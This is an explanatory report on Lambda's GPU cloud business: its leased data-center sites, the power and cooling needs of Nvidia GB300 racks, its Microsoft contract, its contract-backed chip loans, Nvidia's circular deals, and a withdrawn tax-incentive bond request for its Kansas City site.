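# Lambda's Microsoft agreement and its data-center expansion since 2025

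## Lambda before the Microsoft agreement, and how a cloud company houses its chips

Lambda is a US company that rents graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia chips, to developers who use them to train and run AI models. It is one of the "neoclouds", cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI. CoreWeave leads that group, and Lambda, Nebius and Crusoe are smaller and growing fast. In November 2025 Lambda announced a multibillion-dollar contract to provide Microsoft with computing on tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. It has since moved from renting space in other firms' data centers toward running and developing whole sites.

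Machine-learning engineers founded Lambda in 2012, and its early business was hardware. Contrary Research reports that by 2017 it was selling GPU workstations and a server called the Lambda Blade to AI researchers, with prices starting below $20,000. It opened a GPU cloud in 2018. Funding rounds from 2021 onwards let it place thousands of Nvidia GPUs in data centers across the country. Lambda closed the hardware business in August 2025, according to Sacra's *No side quests for Lambda*.

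Lambda's remaining business is a cloud with two products, which Ken Patchett, who runs its data-center infrastructure, described in Lambda's *AI Factories*, an interview from September 2025. On the public cloud, anyone can rent a GPU for anywhere from a few hours to a year. On the private cloud, one customer contracts for a block of 64 to about 40,000 GPUs. When a private contract ends, Lambda can move the chips to the public cloud and keep earning from them. The private contracts are harder to find space for, because tens of thousands of GPUs working as one cluster need tens of megawatts (MW, the industry's unit for data-center size) in one place.

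### Who owns what

To serve a customer, a GPU cloud needs land with a power supply, a building, cooling equipment, GPUs, and software that rents them out. A different firm can own each of these. In Vernon, an industrial city next to Los Angeles, a city-owned utility supplies the electricity and a developer, Prime Data Centers, owns the building. The server maker Supermicro leased 21 MW of space there in June 2024 and passed it on to Lambda, as DCD's *Supermicro leases 21MW at Prime Data Centers facility* reports. The GPUs may belong to the cloud company, to an investor who leases them to it, or to the customer.

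Even very large AI companies often own little of the data-center infrastructure they use. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Other companies carry those assets on their balance sheets and can finance them because Anthropic has promised to pay. Lambda occupies an intermediate position in similar arrangements, renting space from building owners and computing capacity to its own customers. Its share of the assets and obligations depends on how it holds its space.

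Under **colocation**, Lambda rents space, power and cooling for its machines in a data center that another firm runs. It pays a monthly charge plus electricity. Supermicro estimated the Vernon contract at $600 million over ten years, including power and other expected costs, or roughly $2.9 million per megawatt per year. Lambda agreed to cover that sum and an additional monthly charge. Lambda controls the machines and the software, while the landlord looks after the electrical and cooling equipment and bears the risk of construction. Lambda's risk is that it owes ten years of rent whether or not customers renew. It can add machines very quickly to an existing hall with the right equipment, but has to wait for the landlord if the hall is still under construction. Converge Digest's *Lambda and ECL Power Up First Hydrogen-Fueled NVIDIA GB300s* lists two hours as the time needed to bring new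 racks into production at one California site.

A **sole-tenant lease** gives one company a whole building to run, while another party owns it. Lambda then pays for the entire building, full or empty, and for the staff and maintenance that a colocation landlord would provide. It also decides how to lay out and cool the halls, and an outage in the cooling plant becomes its own failure. The sums can be large. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* describes such a commitment by another GPU cloud, TensorWave, which took a 222 MW facility in Texas for an initial 15 years. Reusing an existing building keeps the wait short. Lambda announced its Kansas City site, which it is to develop and operate as sole tenant according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Lambda to establish AI factory facility in Kansas City*, in October 2025 and planned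 to open it in early 2026. ("AI factory" is the industry's name for a data center designed for training and running AI models.)

However, a landlord can build a data center for a single customer and still operate it, which makes the arrangement closer to colocation.

With a **self-developed site**, the company finds the land, secures the power and commissions the building, using its own money or a partner's. It can design for the chips it expects in three years, and it keeps any gain in the property's value. It also bears the risk of delays, cost overruns and a design that turns out wrong. This is the slowest route. Ingram's (2025), a Kansas City business magazine, listed several new data-center campuses around the city that had won approval that year and were due to open in 2027.

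In Fierce Network's *Neocloud Lambda's vision of the future*, Patchett argued against rushing to own data centers. He said Lambda's expertise lay in running a GPU platform. It would probably own and operate data centers one day, but growing too fast could "put $1.5 billion at risk", the amount Lambda had just raised from investors. He also worried that Lambda might build very dense halls that later hardware wouldn't need. That is a reason to rent, though a ten-year lease on an unsuitable hall would also be costly.

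### The rack that sets the requirements

Much of this relies on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a single rack that links 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* lists 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two ordinary processors, and nine switch trays, each with two switching chips. Every GPU has 18 copper links, one to each of the 18 switching chips, so it can reach any other GPU through a single switching chip. Each GPU can exchange 1,800 gigabytes a second over its links, or about 130 terabytes a second for the whole rack, which is why software can treat the 72 GPUs as one very large processor.

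Packing the chips so tightly concentrates the heat. Nvidia puts the rack's maximum draw at 142 kilowatts (kW). Lenovo's version is rated at 135 kW, with peaks up to 155 kW, according to Lenovo Press. Eight power shelves feed the rack, and their power supplies store some energy to smooth out sudden swings in power demand from AI workloads. Nvidia says this cuts peak demand on the grid by up to 30%.

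Patchett said older data centers were built for 2 to 15 kW per rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia aims to solve AI's water consumption problems with direct-to-chip cooling* puts a typical server rack at around 20 kW. One GB300 rack draws far more than either figure, and uses the power allotted to more than nine racks at 15 kW each. A landlord could in principle leave the neighboring rack positions empty and send their power to the one rack.

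Cooling is harder to improvise because liquid has to run through the rack and carry heat directly off the chips, and many older halls have no pipes for it. In *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (2025), Nvidia architect Arts Yang gives a split of 87% liquid cooling and 13% air cooling. Thirteen percent of 142 kW is about 18 kW, which is more heat than the older halls were meant to remove from an entire rack. Each rack also weighs 4,000 pounds, according to Converge Digest, and the floor has to support that weight.

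The supporting equipment adds to the load. In Yang's standard layout, ten racks of storage, networking and management machines accompany every eight GPU racks. This group of 576 GPUs draws about 1.25 MW continuously and needs around 1,000 liters of coolant and 32,000 cubic feet of air a minute. Sixteen such groups, with 9,216 GPUs, draw 19.6 MW, and 21.2 MW at peak. As a rough guide to the figures in Lambda's announcements, a data center of about 20 MW houses just over 9,000 GPUs of this generation.

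Yang's design also links the software that manages the cluster to the building's control system. Sensors in the racks report leaks to the software, and the two systems exchange data on coolant temperature, pressure and flow, as well as requests to shut off the liquid or the electricity. In a colocation hall, the two systems belong to separate companies. Patchett called rack and facility "one engine" in the September interview. The landlord and tenant can coordinate by contract, but the design gives a GPU cloud company a practical reason to run the building itself.

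Older space was still useful to Lambda. Nvidia also sells an air-cooled machine with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs that draws about 14.5 kW, so one machine fits within the upper limit of Patchett's range for older racks. This arrangement takes more floor space. At one machine per cabinet, the 72 GPUs of a GB300 rack would fill nine cabinets, without the fast links that join them in the GB300.

### Lambda's sites in 2025

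Lambda's deployment in Columbus, Ohio, is a typical example of colocation. On June 3, 2025, Lambda (2025) and the data-center operator Cologix announced clusters of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, an earlier Blackwell chip, at a Cologix facility called COL4. Cologix provided the building, Supermicro the servers and Lambda the cloud software. Data Center Frontier's *Cologix Data Center Pact Supercharges AI for the Columbus, Ohio Region* describes the same division of labor. Cologix had 80 MW across its four Columbus data centers, but the companies did not disclose Lambda's share. Supermicro (2025) wrote in August that Lambda had also taken GB200 and GB300 racks, but did not name the sites.

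Companies announced four more arrangements that year, and in each of them another firm provides the building.

| Landlord and site | Announced | Lambda's power | Status at announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, Plano, Texas | May 7, 2025 | Not disclosed | Under construction |
| Cologix, Columbus, Ohio | June 3, 2025 | Not disclosed | Launched |
| EdgeConneX, new building in Chicago | August 21, 2025 | 23 MW | Due in 2026 |
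| EdgeConneX, air-cooled sites in Chicago and Atlanta | August 21, 2025 | Not given separately | Operating |
| ECL, Mountain View, California | September 23, 2025 | Not disclosed | Operating |
| Prime, Vernon, California | November 13, 2025 | 21 MW | First halls online |

Lambda (2025) and EdgeConneX gave a total of more than 30 MW for Chicago and Atlanta, the clearest size given for any of these deals. EdgeConneX is developing the 23 MW building for Lambda alone and already operates the two air-cooled sites, which would have more than 7 MW between them if the total includes them. At Mountain View, ECL makes its own electricity from hydrogen, off the grid. Lambda doubled its space there and installed GB300 racks at the full 142 kW each, so it had the new hardware running in another firm's data center before it had any large building of its own.

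Aligned (2025) promised a liquid-cooled data center in Plano that Lambda would occupy, but did not state its power capacity. Nelson, in *Aligned Partners With Lambda on $700M Data Center Project in Plano*, adds a floor area of 425,000 square feet, an expected opening in 2026 and "more than 5,000 megawatts of future capacity". The last figure cannot be right for one building, since Prime's data center in Vernon has more than half the floor area and a capacity of 33 MW.

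In November 2025, Lambda (2025) and Prime presented 21 MW in Vernon as a new partnership, but the capacity was not new. The amount and the building match the space that Supermicro had leased and sublet to Lambda 17 months earlier. The Real Deal's *Prime opens 243K sf data center in Vernon* (2024) reported that the building was open and fully leased, with Lambda as a subtenant. Counting both the sublease and the partnership would therefore double-count the 21 MW.

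Counts of Lambda's sites vary with what each source includes. Ingram's, drawing on Lambda's website in late October 2025, listed 13 AI factories in seven states: California, Utah, Texas, Illinois, Ohio, Georgia and Virginia. A little later, Patchett told Fierce Network that Lambda was leasing space in around 20 data centers. SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud provider Lambda reportedly raising $350M round* (2026) counted a dozen in January, but described them as sites with liquid-cooled racks, so its count may leave out air-cooled ones.

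Patchett also said Lambda had more than 320 MW "fully leased, signed and committed", against a goal of 3,000 MW by 2030. The deals with published figures, EdgeConneX and Prime, total a little over 50 MW, and Kansas City's initial 24 MW would raise that to about 75 MW. Patchett's statement is therefore the only source for more than three quarters of the 320 MW, and some of it was space Lambda had signed for but could not yet use.

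The evidence on ownership is more consistent. Patchett described leasing as a deliberate strategy and owning as something for later, and no announcement from 2025 names an operating data center that Lambda owned. In October 2025 nearly all of its capacity, and quite possibly all of it, was in other firms' buildings. But in November SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Lambda would use its newly raised capital to build data centers and would hire engineers and supply-chain specialists to speed up the work.

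## The Microsoft agreement and the loans that pay for the chips

Lambda (2025) announced its multiyear, multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft on November 3, two weeks before that investment. The deal covers tens of thousands of GPUs, including some in GB300 NVL72 racks. Stephen Balaban, then chief executive, said Lambda had worked with Microsoft for more than eight years. In Nvidia's standard layout, 20,000 GB300 GPUs would draw a little over 40 MW, about twice the capacity Lambda rents in Vernon.

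Lambda did not disclose the contract's price, length, sites or delivery dates, and the technology news site TechInformed pointed out that the next steps had no dates. Nebius, another neocloud with a Microsoft contract, is publicly listed and disclosed much more. *Nebius' Monster Microsoft Deal Fuels Further Expansion* (Matsumoto, 2025) reported a price of $17.4 billion over five years, which can rise to $19.4 billion, for capacity at one named site in New Jersey. Nebius's filing with the US securities regulator also gave a delivery period of 2025 and 2026.

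The only figure reported for Lambda's contract, more than $2 billion, is weakly sourced to a news post on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Microsoft is paying the British startup Nscale about $23 billion for access to about 200,000 GB300 chips, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). At that price, about $115,000 per chip, $2 billion would pay for about 17,000 chips. The reported figure is therefore plausible for the low end of "tens of thousands", if the two contracts have similar terms.

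Some of that sum may predate November. BeBeez, a European finance news site, described the deal as an expansion of an earlier leasing contract, and The American Bazaar included Lambda in an earlier $33 billion total of Microsoft's commitments to neoclouds. In late August 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Lambda had borrowed about $1 billion for chips that Microsoft would lease. Lambda was therefore apparently still buying hardware for Microsoft almost ten months after the announcement, though the sources did not say whether the chips were for this contract.

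### Why Microsoft rents from a smaller rival

Microsoft is a hyperscaler, one of the largest general cloud companies, and it sells GPU computing to some of the same customers as Lambda. It rents computing from neoclouds such as Lambda because it cannot open its own data centers fast enough, and neoclouds already have the power and the chips. Scott Guthrie, who leads Microsoft's cloud business, told reporters that the company was in "land-grab mode" and had decided not to let capacity constrain it, according to The American Bazaar.

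Renting GPUs from other companies also lets Microsoft sell more of its own data-center capacity, which pays better than using it internally. Tom's Hardware reported that the Nebius capacity in New Jersey was for internal teams building language models and a consumer assistant, while Microsoft kept most of its own capacity for paying customers.

By early November 2025, Microsoft had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds, according to Bloomberg. MEXC listed up to $19.4 billion for Nebius, more than $10 billion for CoreWeave and $9.7 billion for the Australian company Iren, besides the sums for Nscale and Lambda. On those figures, Lambda's share is only about 3%. Microsoft could lose Lambda as a supplier without much trouble, but a $2 billion contract is worth more than two years of Lambda's revenue at its late-2025 rate, which Sacra estimated at $760 million a year.

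Renting probably costs Microsoft more per GPU than owning, because the rent has to cover Lambda's interest and profit, and Microsoft can borrow more cheaply than Lambda. In return, Microsoft can leave when the contract ends, when newer chips will be on sale. Lambda also does the borrowing, so Microsoft gets the computing without the debt, as Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*. Microsoft still owes the rent, and Lambda's lenders rely on its promise to pay.

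### How a contract-backed GPU loan works

A contract-backed GPU loan is a loan to buy GPUs that the borrower repays with what a named customer has agreed to pay to use them. Lambda had previously borrowed against GPUs without such a contract. In a 2024 financing led by the Australian bank Macquarie, the debt was secured by the chips and whatever they earned on the public cloud. Lambda presented it as a way to serve startups that did not want multi-year contracts. This arrangement is weaker because GPUs lose value quickly. Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026) compares the newer, contract-backed loans to power plant financing, where a bank lends because a utility has already agreed to buy the electricity.

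In its simplest form, the loan goes through six steps:

1. A customer with good credit signs a contract to pay for a set amount of computing over several years.
2. Lambda sets up a separate company for the deal. It borrows the money, pledging the servers and the customer's payments to the lenders. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the servers.
3. The company buys the servers.
4. Lambda installs them in a data center with enough power and cooling.
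5. The customer starts to pay once the cluster is in service.
6. Those payments cover the running costs, the interest and part of the debt each month, until the company owes nothing.

A loan is "fully amortizing" if its regular payments clear the whole debt, leaving no large sum due at the end. With such a loan, Lambda doesn't need to find a new lender when its chips are several years old.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the installation. Suppose a company buys servers for $1 billion, using $200 million of its own money and an $800 million loan at 6% a year. Its customer will pay $30 million a month for four years. Housing and running the servers costs $5 million a month, of which $3 million is rent for the hall. The company repays the loan over the same four years in equal monthly payments of about $18.8 million, which leaves it about $6.2 million a month. Over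 48 months that comes to $298 million. The company gets back its $200 million, makes $98 million, and owns four-year-old chips with no debt on them.

If the hall's cooling were six months late, and the lenders had already paid out the loan and expected repayment on the original dates, the company would owe six loan payments and six months of rent, about $131 million, before the customer had paid anything. How much the delay hurts the company depends on whether a late start also moves the end of the customer's contract, a term that outsiders seldom see.

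| Invented figures, in $ million | On time | Six months late, contract end moves | Six months late, contract end fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer payments minus running costs | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| Loan payments | −902 | −902 | −902 |
| Rent while the servers are idle | 0 | −18 | −18 |
| Company's own money | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Profit or loss, before any resale of the chips | 98 | 80 | −70 |

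If the end date moves, the delay costs little overall, but the company has to find $131 million in the meantime. If the date is fixed, the deal loses money. A customer might also have the right to cancel after a long delay, which would be worse than either outcome.

Lenders can protect themselves with a "delayed draw", releasing part of the loan as each cluster goes into service. The company then owes no repayments during the delay, but it has to fund the servers some other way for six months longer. If it used $800 million of short-term debt at 8%, again an invented rate, the extra interest would be $32 million. Global Data Center Hub points out that the borrower still bears the risk of the building stage. A GPU cloud that finances its chips this way therefore has a strong interest in the hall being ready on time, even if a landlord is responsible for it.

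### Lambda's financings since November 2025

The first of them was equity, which Lambda never has to repay. On November 18, Lambda (2025) announced that it had raised over $1.5 billion in a round led by TWG Global, the holding company of the investors Thomas Tull and Mark Walter. Sacra estimates that the round valued Lambda at $5.9 billion, while CFi.CN's *Lambda获10亿债务融资购英伟达AI芯片租给微软* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives $5.43 billion. Equity can pay for what a GPU loan doesn't cover, such as the company's own share of the cost of the servers, or land and buildings.

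In May 2026, Lambda obtained a credit facility for the whole company, which Lambda (2026) put at $1 billion. It enlarged a $275 million facility from August 2025, whose named lenders included J.P. Morgan, Citi, MUFG and Crédit Agricole. Davis Polk's *Lambda $1 billion senior secured credit facility*, a note by Lambda's lawyers, lists $727.5 million in additions: a $100 million loan, a $300 million delayed-draw loan and $327.5 million more on a revolving line, from which Lambda can borrow, repay and borrow again. Lambda may spend the money on GPUs but also on working capital and general purposes, and it named no customer whose payments would repay the debt.

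The August 2026 loan was Lambda's first large contract-backed loan. Reports of its size differ because it grew by $9 million while Lambda was selling it. On August 10, Dina (2026), in *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor*, cited Bloomberg's report that Lambda was offering investors a $917 million loan. The borrowers were two Lambda companies, Lambda Compute II LLC and Lambda Cloud Canada Inc. Investors had already placed orders for nearly $2 billion. Two days later Lambda (2026) set the amount at $926 million, and on August 27 Lambda (2026) announced that the loan had closed at that size.

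The demand also made the loan cheaper. According to CFi.CN's *英伟达AI云伙伴Lambda发行逾9亿杠杆贷款* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the opening terms were up to 3.75 percentage points above the benchmark rate, with investors paying 99 cents for each dollar of debt. Lambda ended up paying 3 points above SOFR, a US benchmark rate that moves with the market, and investors paid 99.5 cents. On $926 million, the 0.75-point difference saves about $7 million in the first year. Moody's rated the loan Baa2, the second-lowest of its ten investment grades.

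Lambda must repay the loan in full by December 31, 2030, on a schedule that it says matches the customer's payments. In the same month, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). CoreWeave's lenders are therefore also relying on demand for three-year-old GPUs.

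Lambda described the customer for its August loan only as "investment-grade". Bloomberg's source said the money was for a contract with Nvidia, and CFi.CN adds that the loan pays for GB300 chips.

The Microsoft debt followed within a day of the closing. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that JPMorgan arranged about $1 billion of short-dated debt and placed it with private investors. JPMorgan declined to comment, and the reports give no interest rate, rating or exact term. CFi.CN notes that the short term implies Lambda expected to install the chips and start earning from them soon. Such debt would suit the months between buying servers and drawing on a longer loan.

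Lambda closed a longer loan, for $1.008 billion, on October 1. Global Data Center Hub, working from Lambda's release, reports a fixed rate of 6.78% and ratings of Baa1 from Moody's, one step above the August loan, and A (low) from Morningstar DBRS. Lambda marketed the loan to insurers, who like fixed payments because they can match them to claims due years ahead. The money is meant to fund three deployments for two unnamed investment-grade customers. Lambda can draw it after closing, but did not disclose the deadline, and can borrow the full amount only if the clusters go into service in time.

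| Date | Financing | Amount | Lead investor or arranger | Rate | Rating | Customer behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 18, 2025 | Equity | Over $1.5 billion | TWG Global | None | None | None |
| May 7, 2026 | Company credit facility | $1 billion, of which $727.5 million added | J.P. Morgan | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None named |
| Aug 27, 2026 | Contract-backed loan | $926 million | Morgan Stanley | SOFR + 3.00% | Baa2 | Nvidia, according to unnamed sources |
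| Aug 28, 2026 (reported) | Short-dated private debt | About $1 billion | JPMorgan | Not reported | Not reported | Microsoft, according to unnamed sources |
| Oct 1, 2026 | Contract-backed loan, delayed draw | $1.008 billion | Not reported | 6.78% fixed | Baa1; A (low) | Two, unnamed |

The debt Lambda added between May and October totals about $3.7 billion, nearly five times its estimated annual revenue at the end of 2025. This total may be too high, because Lambda could have used the October loan to pay off the Microsoft debt, which is almost the same size and came five weeks earlier. No source connects the two loans, but if Microsoft is one of the October customers, they could be paying for some of the same chips.

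The two contract-backed loans are also for servers and the equipment around them. Lambda needs other money to build a data center.

### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and customer

Lambda uses only Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia also owns part of Lambda. Verdict, a business news site, lists it among the new investors in Lambda's $480 million round in February 2025. Nvidia also rents GPUs back from Lambda. In September 2025, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported two contracts from that summer, one for 10,000 chips at $1.3 billion over four years and one for 8,000 chips at $200 million over an unstated period. With these contracts, Nvidia became Lambda's largest customer.

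That report relies on one person with direct knowledge of the deals. Later accounts, including Dina's, repeat the numbers but describe 18,000 servers, which is almost certainly a mistake. For 10,000 chips, $1.3 billion over four years comes to $130,000 each, or about $3.70 an hour, which is close to what Microsoft pays Nscale. If the deal were for 10,000 servers with eight chips each, the price would be under 50 cents per chip per hour. Nvidia may no longer be Lambda's largest customer. If Microsoft's contract is worth more than $2 billion, it is bigger than both of Nvidia's together, although the contract behind the August 2026 loan could be a new one with Nvidia that makes it the largest customer again.

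Martin Peers made the objection in The Information's *Nvidia's Chip Round-Trip Deals* by asking what people would think if Apple set up a company to buy iPhones and then rented them for its own staff. Nvidia invests in a startup, and the startup buys Nvidia's chips, which raises Nvidia's sales. Nvidia then rents the chips, which raises the startup's revenue and helps it go public, and Nvidia's shares in it gain value. An outsider reading either company's accounts would see growing demand for GPUs, some of it from Nvidia itself.

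The August loan adds lenders to this loop. Investors lend Lambda $926 million, Lambda spends much of it on Nvidia's chips, and Lambda repays the investors by 2030 with the rent Nvidia pays. Nvidia gets the sales revenue at the start and pays the rent over more than four years. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warned in June 2026 about chipmakers that take stakes in their customers. It called the terms "typically poorly disclosed" and saw a risk that borrowers pledge the same asset more than once, as Dina reports. Lambda's refusal to name its customers makes such deals harder to check.

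The usual reply is that this matters little to the lenders, because a customer with an investment-grade rating has promised to pay. A lender to Lambda is exposed mainly to Nvidia or Microsoft, and both are much safer borrowers than a neocloud. Dina (2026), in *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*, adds that investors see a supplier's stake in its customers as a problem only if the underlying demand is not real. Lambda does have customers that do not sell it chips, including Microsoft and Hudson River Trading, a trading firm that signed a cloud agreement with it.

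But "investment-grade" describes the customer's ability to pay, and the customer has to pay only if Lambda delivers. The reply also applies only during the contract. After that, Lambda's shareholders own old GPUs and need someone to rent them.

When the customer is Nvidia, the lenders' two protections could also weaken together. A sharp fall in demand for AI computing would reduce the value of the chips that secure the loan and hurt Nvidia's own business. Nvidia has made similar promises to many other neoclouds, and The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens it to a central bank for these companies. Nvidia could easily cover the rent it owes Lambda out of its present earnings, but in a slump many neoclouds would be relying on it at once.

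## The Kansas City site and its withdrawn bond request

On October 28, 2025, Lambda (2025) announced plans to operate a vacant data center from 2009 in Kansas City as its sole tenant. The site was to open in early 2026 with 24 MW and could later grow to more than 100 MW. It would start with more than 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs, a number Lambda expected to double, all serving one unnamed customer under a multi-year agreement. The Missouri Department of Economic Development put the first phase at "upwards of half a billion dollars" and expected it to employ "several" people, plus contractors.

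Neither announcement gave an address. When a local newspaper asked for it, the head of the county's economic development council said she was under a non-disclosure agreement, according to The Platte County Landmark's *State-of-the-art AI factory to locate here* (2025). She would confirm only that the building was in the AirWorld Center, a business park beside Kansas City International Airport. Data Center Map's *Lambda Kansas City*, an entry in an industry directory, places it at 11155 N Airworld Drive. Bank of America once owned a two-building data center campus there, and a joint venture of Lincoln Rackhouse and Principal Real Estate Investors bought it in 2018. The directory states that Lambda "acquired" the building, but Lambda describes itself as a tenant, which is better evidence. The directory still refers questions about the address to Lincoln Rackhouse, so the joint venture is probably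 the landlord.

### Why Lambda chose an old data center

Connecting a new data center to the grid can take longer than any other step, because the utility may first have to build new lines and a substation. A former data center already has a building and a grid connection sized for servers. Lambda said the Kansas City project would let it "repurpose unused power".

Lambda promised to open its Kansas City site within a few months of announcing it, a faster schedule than those of two new campuses near the airport. Port KC, the city's port authority, approved bonds for Google's Project Mica in July 2025, and the campus was still under construction in November 2026. Ingram's reported that construction of Project Kestrel, the second campus, which is reportedly also Google's, would start in 2026 and that the build-out would take 20 years.

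The old building would still have needed a lot of work to house GB300 racks. Lambda would have to add liquid cooling and probably rearrange the electrical supply inside the halls. The grid connection might also be too small for the later phases, or even for the first.

### Checking the figures

If the announced 10,000 GPUs are all in GB300 NVL72 racks, they fill about 139 racks. The announced 24 MW works out to 2.4 kW of site power per GPU. In Nvidia's standard layout, each GPU accounts for about 2.1 kW in continuous use and 2.3 kW at peak, including its share of storage and networking. The announced power is therefore just enough for that many chips, and it would be very tight if it also has to run the cooling plant.

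However, the ratio isn't enough to identify the machines. Nvidia's air-cooled Blackwell Ultra servers need about 1.8 kW per GPU, so 10,000 GPUs in those servers would also fit within 24 MW. Lambda named the chip in its announcement, but not the rack.

Doubling the GPUs would take about 48 MW at the same ratio, and 100 MW would support roughly 42,000 GPUs. Fitting 100 MW into one building looks ambitious. Data Center Map lists the building at 259,110 square feet, only slightly larger than Prime's 33 MW data center in Vernon. Lambda would have to fit three times as much power into a similar space or expand into another building.

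The cost is at least $50,000 per GPU if the count is close to 10,000. Both numbers are minimums, so the true ratio could be higher or lower. It isn't clear what the $500 million covers. The Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Edged Data Centers opens new data center in Kansas City* reports an investment of more than $143 million for another data center in the city. That site has a capacity of 26 MW, so the investment is about $5.5 million per megawatt, compared with almost $21 million for Lambda. Edged provides space for other companies' machines, so the gap suggests that Lambda's figure includes at least some of the servers. At Edged's cost per megawatt, the building work would cost about $132 million of the $500 million, leaving about $37,000 per GPU for everything else.

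These checks show that the plan was plausible in theory, but not whether Lambda ordered the chips or who would pay for them.

No source identifies Microsoft or Nvidia as the customer for the Kansas City site. Lambda did not name a customer when it announced the site. It announced its Microsoft agreement six days later, without naming a site. The size of the cluster there fits Nvidia's reported contract to rent 10,000 chips from Lambda at least as well as it fits the "tens of thousands" in the Microsoft agreement.

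### The tax exemption and the bonds

Missouri offered the project a sales tax exemption, and Lambda later sought further tax relief through Port KC.

*KC leaders who courted data centers now want to slow them down* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports that Missouri has exempted data centers' equipment and electricity from sales tax since 2015. The state said in October 2025 that Lambda would benefit from this program. Most of the saving comes when the company buys its servers. At a hypothetical tax rate of 8%, Lambda would save $32 million on $400 million of equipment. A 24 MW site running constantly uses about 210,000 megawatt-hours a year. At a hypothetical price of $70 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost $14.7 million, and the exemption would save Lambda about $1.2 million a year. The governments that would otherwise have collected the tax lose this revenue.

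The bonds are harder to follow because their headline amounts look like public spending. *Kansas City port will bond big to burnish shopping district* (Shea, 2026) describes a Port KC bond issue for another project as "a vehicle to offer tax incentives". Under the usual Missouri arrangement, the agency issues bonds up to an agreed limit and becomes the legal owner of the building or equipment. The company or its lender often buys the bonds, so the project's funding is private. The company leases the property from the agency and its rent repays the bonds, which means that a company that bought the bonds itself is in effect paying itself.

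Because a public agency owns the property during the lease, the company pays little or no property tax on it, apart from any smaller sum it has agreed to pay instead. The company takes the property back when the lease ends. The agency can also pass on its exemption from sales tax on construction materials. Other applicants at Port KC in May 2026 asked for relief from taxes on real estate, personal property and construction materials. "Personal property" includes business equipment, which for an AI data center means the servers. For Project Mica, Axios' *Port KC approves $10B data hub funding* (2025) reports that only $1 billion of the $10 billion was for construction, with the rest for internal systems and infrastructure upgrades.

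| Project | Bond limit | Tax relief | What the company agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Mica, Kansas City | $10 billion | 75% of property tax for 25 years | $1.75 million for workforce programs |
| Metrobloks, in nearby Liberty | $1.4 billion | $202.7 million over 25 years | $28 million |
| Lambda's Project Blitz, Kansas City | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The tax subsidy can be much smaller than the bond limit, as it is for the Liberty project, which the city of Liberty approved itself. According to KCUR's *Liberty welcomes AI data center with $200 million in tax breaks* (2026), the tax relief is about 14% of the value of the bonds. At that ratio, bonds covering Lambda's first $500 million would have provided about $72 million in tax relief. Metrobloks expects to create 30 jobs in Liberty, so the relief there comes to almost $7 million per job.

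If the company fails, the bondholders bear the loss, because the bonds are repaid only from the company's payments. The public loses the tax it doesn't collect. If a data center would otherwise owe $10 million a year in property tax (again an invented figure), it would pay $2.5 million a year on Google's terms, and schools and other local services would receive $187.5 million less over 25 years.

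Supporters of such deals can answer that a company that stays away pays no tax. That argument is weaker for Lambda because it had announced the site, the customer agreement and an opening date more than six months before its request came before Port KC. But it had named Port KC as a local partner in the original announcement, so it may have counted on the relief from the start.

### Project Blitz

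The request reached Port KC's development committee on May 11, 2026, under the name "Project Blitz". Sarah Bleha took notes for Kansas City Documenters, a program that pays residents to cover public meetings. Her notes, *Port Authority of Kansas City* (2026), record that the agency's chief executive, Jon Stephens, called the project an "AI factory and research facility" that was "much different" from a traditional data center. He gave no location or bond amount. At the staff's request, the committee held the item over until the staff could provide more information about its benefits.

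The next request on the agenda was far more detailed. A truck supplier sought up to $50 million in bonds for a building at a stated address, with up to 300 jobs at an average salary of about $81,000. The committee held over that request too, so that the city's public schools could comment on the tax relief.

Lambda had withdrawn its application by June 3. In *Northland AI data center withdraws bond application with Port KC*, Ledonne identified Project Blitz as Lambda's building on Airworld Drive and reported that several residents objected after it appeared on the agenda. One of them, Cody Boston, complained that the conversations were "happening behind closed doors" and worried about the strain on the power grid. Ledonne asked Port KC about the transparency concerns. A day later its spokesman, Patrick Pierce, replied that after further discussions the developer had "agreed to voluntarily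 withdraw" its application. Pierce gave no reason, though his wording suggests that the agency had some part in the decision. Lambda did not respond to Ledonne's questions.

The complaint about secrecy is well supported. County officials had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the head of the agency considering the tax relief publicly described the project without giving its location. The concern about the grid is harder to assess. Ledonne mentions campuses that could use 800 MW and 9 million gallons of water a day, but Lambda's first phase would need 3% of that power. Lambda has not published an estimate of its water use.

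The state and the local utility, Evergy, gave conflicting accounts of the site's power supply. Lambda's electricity was due to start on June 1, 2026, several months after the planned opening. In a letter to a Lambda executive, the state's Department of Natural Resources wrote that Evergy might have only part of the supply ready by then, with the rest following in late summer. Evergy told Ledonne that the site had "enough power available today" to operate fully. The utility knows its network best, but it has an interest in denying a shortage. An upgrade finished after the department wrote its letter could explain the difference.

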